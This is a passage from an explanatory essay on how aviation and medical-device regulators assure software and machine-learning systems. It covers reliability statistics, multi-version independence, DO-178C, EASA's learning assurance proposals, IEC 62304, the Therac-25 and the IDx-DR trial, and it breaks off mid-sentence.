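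They reply that assessors use judgement anyway, and that stating it as a probability lets others question it. Sizewell B's main protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the regulators accepted one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that, with reasonable confidence in the stricter figure, everyone could treat the looser one as certain. By the formula above, that would require 99.91% confidence in the stricter figure before testing, and nobody had established how confident the assessors were.

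This is a good reason to put a number on the judgement, but the number may still be wrong. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 similarly assessed systems would ever fail, or counting how many have failed in service, and admit that both approaches have weaknesses. A regulator can also recalculate the result using a less confident expert's judgement, and require enough tests that the two results differ little.

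The fault-freeness argument suits simple software. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, considers perfection possible for sufficiently simple programs. A generative model that already gives wrong answers in ordinary use has zero probability of being perfect.

Field data are more useful prior evidence for machine learning, and developers can collect them by running a component in "shadow mode", where it processes real inputs but controls nothing. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, warn against combining all the results into one failure probability. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in heavy rain and one in 10,000 otherwise. If 1% of pedestrians appear in heavy rain, the overall rate is about one in 5,000, which hides the much higher rate in heavy rain. Herd and colleagues keep a separate estimate for each situation and weight each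 one by how often that situation occurs.

### Why two channels rarely fail independently

Designers can also add a second system that does the same job, so that an accident requires both to fail. If each system fails once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both fail on the same demand once in a million. A few thousand tests of each system would then support a claim that would otherwise take millions of tests.

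But, as with the program versions discussed earlier, programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard demands. Let d(t) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on demand t. Two versions written separately will both fail on that demand with probability d(t)². Averaged over the operational profile, this gives

P(both fail) = (mean of d)² + variance of d

The variance is zero only if all demands are equally hard. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each version has a 10% chance of failing on any of them, and no version fails on the others. Each version fails once in 1,000 demands on average, but two versions fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with using such an analysis to show that designers cannot assume independence as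 a matter of principle.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the classic experiment, which an earlier section cited for finding far more joint failures than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

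Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, but eight programs failed together on some tests. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misrepresenting it. Most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience, and a program counted as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, although only one of those results was the decision to launch. These limits make the size of the effect a poor guide to modern aircraft or reactors, but they don't justify assuming independence. A partial replication by Hatton also found that versions failed together. Hatton later argued that using several versions can still usefully improve reliability.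 This is compatible with the formula, since the second channel in the example above makes failure ten times rarer, though not a thousand times.

Researchers now also study whether programs written by AI fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines code that 12 language models wrote for 224 problems. It measures how much the programs differ separately from whether they fail on the same inputs, because two programs can be written differently and still share a mistake.

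Littlewood and Rushby's way around the problem is to pair a complex channel with one simple enough to be fault-free. If the complex channel A fails on a share a of demands, and the simple channel B is fault-free with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≤ a(1 − p)

A and B can both fail only if B has a fault. Even if a faulty B fails every time A does, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most A's failure probability multiplied by the chance that B has a fault. Multiplying is valid even when some demands are harder than others, because whether B has a fault does not vary from one demand to the next. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 99% chance of being fault-free, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

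The assessor's doubts about the two channels can still be connected. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both teams have misunderstood the hazard. If they have, A fails on 9% of demands and B fails on the same demands. Otherwise, A fails once in 10,000 demands and B is fault-free. A's average failure probability is still about one in 1,000, and B is still 99% likely to be fault-free. But both channels fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.09, or 9 in 10,000, so the second channel adds almost no protection. The same risk applies to a simple monitor that checks a generative model, discussed in a later section. The monitor's designers need a separate hazard analysis as well as separate code.

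## How aviation certifies software and machine learning

Aviation engineers calculate how often hardware will fail, but regulators judge software by how carefully its makers specified, built and checked it, an assessment that doesn't produce a failure rate.

### How often each kind of failure may happen

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often a "failure condition" may occur, which is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or mistakes, such as the loss of every airspeed display. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, 2024) ranks failure conditions by the severity of their effects and gives an acceptable probability for each rank. The circular describes one way for makers of large aeroplanes to comply with the rule on system safety, and they may propose others.

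| Severity | Effect | FAA's term | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
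| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion |

The word "about" leaves some room. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

The limit of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Engineers assumed that an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them. The FAA introduced numerical probabilities in 1982 so that adding safety-critical systems to aircraft would not make catastrophic accidents more likely.

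A catastrophic condition must have a low probability, and no single failure may cause one. Designers therefore have to assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is. The FAA counts several failures as one if the maker cannot show that they are independent. For example, if two flight computers share a power supply, the loss of that supply is one failure even though both computers stop.

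Suppose an aircraft has two computers with separate power supplies, and each breaks down once in 100,000 hours. If the breakdowns are independent and both computers work at take-off, the chance of losing both in a one-hour flight is one in ten billion, well within the limit.

The result is worse if the backup can fail unnoticed. For hidden failures that designers cannot eliminate, one method the FAA accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below one in 1,000. This allows 100 hours between checks of the backup. But the backup would then be out of action for one hour in 2,000 on average, and the chance of losing both computers would be about five in a billion per hour. To reduce that chance to one in a billion, the airline would have to check the backup every 20 hours.

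These calculations exclude the software. If both computers run the same program, one fault can stop them both, and the FAA does not ask for the probability that such a fault exists. It calls mistakes in requirements, design or code "errors", which may cause failures but are not failures themselves. The FAA also considers it infeasible for now to calculate the probability of mistakes by pilots or mechanics.

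According to paragraph 5.3.4 of the circular, engineers traditionally found software errors by inspecting a system and testing it exhaustively, which can still work for a simple system. For a complex system, they may be unable to identify every state that it and the systems around it can be in, or the number of tests may be impractical. Manufacturers may then use development assurance, which must be more rigorous when the possible effects of an error are more severe.

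The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore a target for a failure condition, not a measured failure rate for software. To show that a catastrophic condition meets the target, makers calculate the probability of combinations of hardware failures and rely on development assurance for the code. Testing could not supply the software failure rate this calculation would need, as an earlier section explained. Even for hardware, the FAA warns that meeting the target provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

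### What DO-178C requires

The FAA accepts DO-178C, a standard from the American organisation RTCA, as a guide to development assurance for aircraft software. Holloway and Graydon recount its history in *Explicate ’78* (2018). RTCA published the first version in 1982 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. Regulators recognised DO-178C, an update of DO-178B, in 2013.

The standard lists objectives, such as showing that the finished program meets its requirements, and leaves the choice of method largely to the maker. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect the software could have on the aircraft. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

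| Level | Worst effect of the software | Objectives | Objectives with independent checking | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Engineers assign the level when they assess the safety of the whole aircraft. A second, independent system can reduce the level. If a catastrophe can occur only when both systems go wrong, ARP4754, the companion standard for whole systems, lets the maker develop both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to a level as low as C. Such independence is hard to establish for software.

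The developers then turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements. For software at Level C or above, they also write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Reviewers check that each requirement follows from the one above it and that the code meets the requirements.

Testers write tests from the requirements, not the code. Suppose the software should allow reverse thrust only if the pilot has pulled the lever and either both landing gears are compressed or the wheels are spinning. Normal-range tests cover ordinary landings and values at the edges of the permitted ranges. Robustness tests cover abnormal events, such as an impossible speed reading from a wheel sensor, a restart during landing or a timer overflow. Robustness testers look for failures much as adversarial testers do, but the requirements define the correct response.

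### Measuring structural coverage

While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. At Level C, they have to reach every statement. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC, which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the reverse-thrust rule:

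| Test | Lever pulled | Both gears compressed | Wheels spinning | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, so they show that the lever matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the landing gear, and tests 3 and 4 for the wheels.

Suppose a programmer reversed the wheel signal, so that the code treats stationary wheels as spinning. Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes of the decision, which satisfies Level B. The program passes both but fails tests 3 and 4. For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC usually takes n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^n. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

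If the tests leave some code unexercised, the developers have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose, in which case they remove it. Structural coverage therefore checks whether the tests and requirements account for the existing code. It cannot reveal missing code, so the A320 software at Warsaw could have passed a full set of MC/DC tests.

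### Reliability models and service history

On software reliability models, DO-178C keeps the position of its predecessor and gives no guidance on using them.

The standard allows some credit for service history, the record of software already in use. The maker has to show that it controlled the versions, that users reported problems reliably and that the old operating conditions resemble the new ones. The authority also considers the length of the record, the errors that occurred and any later changes to the program.

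A long record without a failure can be strong evidence that software meets a modest target. By the formula for failure-free running, 300,000 representative hours without a failure are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that software meets the target for a major condition. But even ten million such hours show only that the failure rate is below 300 times the target for a catastrophic condition. At Level A, service history can therefore supplement the evidence about development but cannot show that the software meets the target.

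### What a certificate asserts

The authority certifies an aircraft, engine or propeller and approves software only as part of that product. A certificate normally means that the maker has met the objectives for the software's level, not that the software has no faults. Makers may deliver software with known problems if they have assessed the effect on safety, and the FAA has a separate circular on managing these open problem reports.

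The certificate also does not show that the requirements were right. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The software did what Boeing had specified. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds.

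Those mistakes were in the safety assessment, and Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C depends fundamentally on that separate process. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA in a 2020 act to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times. The FAA did so in its 2024 circular.

The earlier criticism that a strict process does not establish a failure rate also applies to DO-178C's levels. Going from Level B to Level A adds two objectives and requires independent checks on 12 more, while the acceptable probability of the associated failure condition falls by a factor of 100. DO-178C contains no data showing that this extra work makes software 100 times less likely to fail. When Holloway and Graydon rewrote the standard as an explicit argument, they found it difficult to discern its warrants, the reasons each piece of evidence supports its conclusion.

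The best defense of how aviation certifies software is the safety record of airliners. But if a fleet flies a billion hours without a crash caused by software, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of such crashes is at most three per billion hours, and only for the programs in that fleet. Applying this limit to a new program means assuming that it resembles the old ones. That assumption is reasonable when the same company writes another flight-control program in the same way, but much less so for a neural network.

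### Refutation

The FAA's probabilities do not cover sabotage, since nobody can calculate how often someone will attack an aircraft or how skilled the attacker will be. Aviation has separate security standards. DO-356A and its technically identical European counterpart, ED-203A, require refutation, in which testers try to disprove the claim that a system is secure.

*Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives* (Butcher, 2021) explains the method for a British aerospace research project. Butcher's employer, AdaCore, sells software development tools.

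The standards advise makers to keep refutation separate from verification. Testers verifying a program start from its requirements, while those trying to refute its security take an attacker's perspective. The maker's own staff or an outside contractor can do the refutation. They may fuzz the system, analyse its code, try to break into it or try to prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur.

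Testers must meet three objectives: look for new vulnerabilities, test how exposed each one is in the aircraft, and follow a written plan, analysing and explaining the results. The certification authority normally approves the plan before they start. The maker must fix each vulnerability found, guard against it with a security measure, deal with it elsewhere in the aircraft or justify accepting the risk.

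A maker can therefore finish refutation by completing the plan and settling every finding. The standards set no minimum number of tests or hours, and engineers in the British project complained that they had no guidance on how much testing is enough. Butcher suggests that a fuzzing plan should state how much of the code the sample inputs must reach before fuzzing starts, and how many runs to complete before it stops. The number of runs should take account of the system's complexity and the importance of the security measure under test.

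Structural coverage is a poor way to decide when to stop testing. In an example from Butcher, a set of tests achieves 100% MC/DC and finds no bugs. Running the same tests again without resetting the program between them also achieves 100%, but this time it causes a buffer overflow that an attacker might be able to exploit.

Testers also need an oracle, which is a way to tell when a test has failed. Programs written in Ada can check for such overflows as they run, but those in C often cannot, so testers have to add a detector.

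Butcher argues that if the maker corrects or mitigates every defect that refutation finds, there is a strong case that no vulnerabilities remain. This goes too far, and Butcher acknowledges that a badly planned campaign can miss vulnerabilities. The standards refer to excluding unwanted behaviour to an "acceptable level of confidence", which is a judgement, not a statistical confidence level. A regulator can use refutation to require a planned search for failures, and a decision on each one, without treating the result as a failure rate.

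### Why machine learning does not fit DO-178C

A neural network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers. A test with a single photograph can run almost all of that code and may achieve full structural coverage. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers learned from data, and a reviewer cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. The requirements are also incomplete, because engineers use networks for tasks they cannot describe with exact rules, such as recognising another aircraft against any sky. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of the existing standards to this change from requirements to data.

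A neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, although EUROCAE's WG-114, a European working group on AI standards for aviation, describes AI as fundamentally non-deterministic. The greater difficulty is that nobody can list the inputs on which the network will be wrong.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) faced this problem when companies proposed putting neural networks in aircraft systems. It responded with a special condition, a requirement for designs that existing rules do not adequately cover. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in EASA's first concept paper on machine learning. This makes those objectives compulsory for the projects concerned, although the concept paper itself has no legal force.

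### EASA's proposals

EASA published the third version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. The earlier versions covered AI that helps a person decide (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). According to EASA's announcement (2026), this version adds Level 3, in which the person may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. Comments closed on 12 August.

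These levels measure how much a person hands over to the AI. They are separate from the assurance levels, which measure how severe a failure could be. A Level 1 system can need strict assurance if a pilot will act on its advice during landing.

Binding rules are further behind. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as proposed.

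EASA's method, learning assurance, keeps the usual sequence of requirements, implementation and testing, and adds a second sequence for collecting data, training the model and checking what it learned. Applicants must declare an operational design domain, such as daylight flight above a certain height in specified weather. They must then show that the data represent that domain and that the model performs well enough within it.

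*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, explains that EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. Although engineers cannot tell which requirement produced a particular output, they can tell whether the input was inside the domain. This is weaker evidence than tracing the output to a requirement. If a detector misses an aircraft in clear daylight, well within its domain, engineers can conclude from the domain only that the test results should have applied.

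### Performance on new data

A model can perform well on its training data and badly on new data, so EASA expects applicants to show that it generalises. One way to express this is a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the model's error rate on new inputs from the same source. If the training process could have produced any of H different models, and the chosen model makes errors on a share ê of n independent training examples, a standard bound on its true error rate e is

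e ≤ ê + √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where 1 − δ is the confidence. The bound gets looser as H increases, because a process that can choose among more models is more likely to find one that fits the training data by luck.

For large networks, this formula can be useless. A network with a million 32-bit weights could be any of 2^32,000,000 models, so ln H is about 22 million. With a million training images, the formula adds 3.3 to the training error, so its upper limit on the error rate is about 330% even if the network makes no errors in training. Newer formulas give tighter limits, but testing on separate data usually gives a more useful one.

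If engineers keep 10,000 images out of training and test the finished model on them, H is 1 and ln H is 0. At 95% confidence, the formula adds only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error rate. A detector that misses 1% of aircraft in these images would have an upper limit of 2.2%, and an exact calculation reduces that limit to about 1.2%.

Both limits apply only if the test images represent the operational design domain. Even with a good test result, they are far from the figures in the FAA's table. A miss rate of 1.2% per aircraft could be acceptable if pilots and other equipment caught most of the missed aircraft, but designers would then need evidence of how often the detector, the pilots and the other equipment all miss the same aircraft.

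The model must also be robust. Testers may dim an image slightly or add noise and check that the output hardly changes, then try harder conditions such as fog, glare and a dirty lens. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Covering them all requires a deliberate search as well as a representative sample.

Researchers are still working on practical methods for these checks. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final report of a two-year project in which Airbus Protect and two partners looked for ways to show compliance with learning assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

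### Credit for making flying safer

Conventional certification considers the harm a system could cause if it fails, but gives no credit for the accidents the system prevents. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that under Proposed Issue 03, an AI system with a demonstrable "net safety benefit" could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would decide each case.

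Suppose small aircraft of one type have ten collisions in a given number of flight hours. A detector would prevent six of them but cause one new collision by distracting pilots with false alarms. Requiring the strictest development process could delay the detector or make it too expensive for most owners, and more people would die. This is a good argument for the proposal, but it depends on knowing all three numbers, which are hard to estimate because collisions are rare. The proposal would require a statistical estimate of benefit, and aviation rules have avoided statistical estimates for software.

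Proposed Issue 03 also allows "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights without its output reaching the pilots. These can show how many aircraft the detector would have found and how many false alarms it would have raised, but not how pilots would react to the alarms. Estimating the net benefit would therefore also require simulator trials or a limited introduction into service.

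EASA also plans to keep checking systems after approval. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service.

### Large language models

Proposed Issue 03 covers large language models. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a company may use a model it buys ready-made, subject to strict limits on how critical the use is and careful evaluation of the model's performance. The company usually cannot inspect the model's training data, so it cannot provide the evidence central to learning assurance. Limiting the possible harm is a sensible substitute for that evidence, provided the model is used only in the role EASA approved. EASA considers it impossible at present to certify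 artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do almost any task.

### ED-324 and the FAA's roadmap

EUROCAE and the American standards organisation SAE International are writing a development standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is intended to do part of what DO-178C does for ordinary code, but for learned models. Their joint committee began work in 2019. It released a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

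It is still a draft as of early December 2026. EUROCAE gives a target date of 31 December, and plans to publish supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Earlier test results may no longer apply to a system that changes in flight. The roadmap proposes starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. It sets no performance targets and creates no new certification requirements, so an American applicant who wants to use a neural network today has to agree with the FAA case by case on what evidence to provide.

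### AI as a tool

Some aviation AI is used only on the ground. At EASA's AI Days conference in August 2025, Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model (EASA, 2025). The company was working with EASA under an arrangement for exploring new technology.

Under EASA's proposal, an AI tool like this may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies every output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C already applies similar logic to the tools that developers use to write and test software.

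Suppose a mechanic asks such an assistant why a warning light came on, and it suggests a faulty valve. If the mechanic tests the valve and follows the approved manual, a wrong suggestion mainly wastes time. But if the mechanic replaces the valve and releases the aircraft because the assistant's output ruled out any other fault, the airline is relying on the assistant.

A mechanic can check what an assistant includes more easily than what it leaves out. A test can confirm that the valve is faulty without revealing a second fault that the assistant failed to mention. To verify the answer fully, the mechanic would also have to work through the manual's other possible causes, losing much of the time saved. EASA also warns that people may trust an AI system too much and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An airline that wants to avoid qualifying the tool would therefore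 need evidence that its mechanics still make these checks after months of good suggestions.

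## How medical devices are cleared

Medical-device makers decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, within the limits of regulations and standards, and a regulator reviews their reasoning and evidence. The FAA, by contrast, gives every maker of large aeroplanes the same table of acceptable failure probabilities. In the United States, most devices that need review go through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA clears a device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and the De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

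### Estimating risk under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Van Vroonhoven, who led the working group responsible for the standard, describes its process in six steps in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*.

The maker of an infusion pump would first write a plan stating which risks it will accept. It would then list hazards such as an overdose, trace the events that could lead from each to an injury, and estimate the risk. If a risk is too high, the maker can change the design, add protection such as an alarm or, as a last resort, warn the user. It then judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable as a whole, checks that it has carried out the plan, and keeps collecting information after the pump goes on sale.

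The analysis has to include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which may be intentional. It therefore has to cover a nurse typing 0010 instead of 10, even if the manual says not to add leading zeros.

Manufacturers often use a chart with severity along one side, from minor to fatal, and probability along the other, from improbable to frequent. They mark each square as negligible, unacceptable or in need of further reduction. Each manufacturer chooses its own levels and may count harm per use, per device or per hour, so "remote" can mean different things for two similar pumps.

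To fill in the chart, the maker needs the probability of harm, which depends on a chain of events. Suppose the software sets a dangerous rate once in 10,000 uses, nurses overlook one wrong rate in ten, and one overlooked error in five causes serious injury. Serious injury then occurs once in 500,000 uses. The maker can study how often nurses overlook a wrong rate and how patients respond to one. The software's failure probability is harder to support with evidence, and a maker that wants an acceptable result can be tempted to choose a low number.

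### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents, some fatal, in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. AECL assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy and four in a billion to it selecting the wrong mode, but did not justify either number. It assumed testing had already dealt with programming errors, so it left them out of the tree. Supporting the first figure at 95% confidence would take 300 billion treatments without a failure, by the formula for failure-free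 testing.

AECL also used a "generic failure rate" of one in 10,000 per hour for software events, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*. It based this rate on the software's past performance. The rate is much more believable than one in 100 billion, and 30,000 representative hours could support it for one kind of failure. But there is no reason for every kind of software failure to have the same rate, and AECL's final report acknowledged that the results depended on the rate chosen.

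One of the faults appeared when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The machine could then deliver a high-energy beam without the equipment that should have spread and weakened it. Only fast typists triggered the fault, so it became more likely as operators gained practice. No matter how long it ran, a test with inexperienced operators would have missed the fault.

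An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault, but its independent protective circuits prevented an overdose. AECL left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead, and the unsupported probabilities made that decision look safe.

### When to assume that software will fail

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical-device software, originally ruled out such reasoning. Under the 2006 text, if a hazard could result from software not meeting its specification, the probability of that malfunction "shall be assumed to be 100%" (quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers).

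Under this assumption, the pump in the earlier example would seriously injure one patient in 50. To bring the risk back down to one in 500,000, the maker could add a mechanical limiter that fails to stop a dangerous rate only once in 10,000 times, provided its failures are independent of the nurse's mistakes. Working software does not fail on every use, but the assumption is useful because it leads designers to add protection that still works when the software fails.

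A 2015 amendment narrowed the instruction. The standard still says that the probability of a software failure "shall be assumed to be 1", but only for deciding the software's safety class. Team-NB's *EN 62304:2006* (2015), written for an association of European device assessors, explained that even under the original text, makers could reduce risk by making a failure less probable, although the class did not depend on probability.

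IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) classifies software by the worst harm it could contribute to after the maker accounts for protections outside the software. Software is in Class C if the remaining risk is unacceptable and could involve death or serious injury, and in Class B if the remaining risk is unacceptable but could involve only a lesser injury. Class A is for software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or whose remaining risk is acceptable. Like aviation's assurance levels, the class determines how much development work and documentation the standard requires.

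The 2006 text let makers lower the class by one level if they added hardware protection. The amendment also accepts independent software and healthcare procedures, such as a second nurse checking the dose. Such procedures can be weaker than a mechanical limiter, because a nurse who has seen many correct doses may stop checking carefully.

Current FDA guidance is also less absolute than the 2006 text. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) warns that unrealistically low estimates of software failure can lead to the wrong safety measures. It says that in some cases makers may do better to identify the dangerous failures than to estimate their probability. Where a worst-case assumption is appropriate, the failure probability "should be set to 1".

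The Johner Institute welcomes the change because assuming certain failure makes almost any software-only product look unacceptable. A program that recommends drug doses, for example, has no mechanical limiter as a backup. The institute suggests that makers can assume a failure probability of one in 100 uses or lower for new software if they develop it well and their tests cover nearly all the code. But code coverage doesn't establish a failure probability, as the aviation standards show. Makers have little excuse for not testing the assumption, since a limit this modest can be checked with 300 representative uses.

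### What a maker submits

The FDA recommends one of two levels of documentation. The higher level applies if a software failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury before the maker adds any protection. A pump with a good mechanical limiter might therefore need the higher level even though its software is in a low class under IEC 62304.

At both levels, the maker submits:

- its risk management plan, assessment and report
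- the software's requirements and diagrams of its structure
- a summary of all testing, with expected and actual results for the complete system
- a history of the tested versions
- a list of known faults that remain, with their effect on safety.

The higher level adds the detailed design and the results of tests on individual parts of the program and on how they work together. For devices that use machine learning, the FDA also asks where the training data came from and how the maker looked for bias. The FDA accepts a declaration of conformity to IEC 62304 in place of some documents about the development process.

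The list does not include a measured software failure rate. For most devices, as for aircraft, the evidence about software comes mainly from development assurance and tests against requirements. The Ivenix pump reached hospitals through this system and still froze when a nurse typed 0010.

European assessors also see only part of the evidence. Team-NB said their audits could sample a maker's records to check whether it was applying IEC 62304, but could not show full compliance. A testing laboratory could show full compliance by examining the product's documents or auditing the development process.

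### Where makers have to search for failures

Cybersecurity rules provide a firmer basis for adversarial testing. Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. According to the FDA, the section requires anyone seeking clearance or approval for a "cyber device" (broadly, one with software that can connect to the internet) to submit evidence about its security. Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA Premarket Cybersecurity* lists the legal duties: a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, processes for keeping the device secure and updated, and a list of its software components.

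The tests themselves are in guidance that the FDA (2026) issued in final form in February. Blue Goat Cyber (2026) counts ten testing activities, including:

- penetration testing, in which people try to break into the device
- fuzz testing
- abuse and misuse testing
- attempts to combine small vulnerabilities into a serious attack.

The company, which sells such tests, calls them required, but the FDA presents its guidance as recommendations. A maker can propose another approach in place of the tests, but the FDA may refuse the device if the maker does not show that it is reasonably secure, as Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) points out.

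The penetration test report identifies the testers and describes their independence from the developers, what they attacked, how long they worked, their methods and their findings. These details let a reviewer judge how hard the testers tried, but even a thorough test that finds nothing doesn't establish the probability of a break-in.

Searching for vulnerabilities is most useful when the maker can fix them. Morgan Lewis observes that guidance from 2025 did not explain how makers could comply for older devices that can no longer receive security updates. If a new vulnerability is found in one of these devices, the device may have to be disconnected from the network or replaced.

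### Where makers have to count errors

Diagnostic AI needs statistical evidence because errors are expected. The two standard measures are sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the system identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears.

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI to receive FDA authorisation. It checks photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the study behind the authorisation.

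The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Clinic staff with standardised training photographed their eyes, and IDx-DR made a diagnosis from the photographs. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin served as the oracle. They graded wider photographs and three-dimensional scans taken by certified photographers, which could show damage that the clinic photographs missed. The specialists found more than mild disease in 198 participants.

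| Measure | Threshold set in advance | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Share of participants with usable images | – | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

This was a good operational test in several respects. The participants were the kind of people the system was meant for, the thresholds were fixed beforehand, and the oracle did not depend on the AI. But although the measured sensitivity was above 85%, its confidence interval extended down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity was above 85%. With 198 patients, a system with a true sensitivity of 82% would have about a 13% chance of scoring above 85%.

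To show at 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 85%, a maker has to show that the system misses fewer than 15% of patients with the disease. The formula for failure-free testing gives a minimum of 19 such patients, but only if the system detects the disease in all of them. A realistic plan has to allow for misses, and its size depends on how good the system really is. These are approximate numbers for an 80% chance of success, if 23.8% of participants have the disease, the share reported in the trial:

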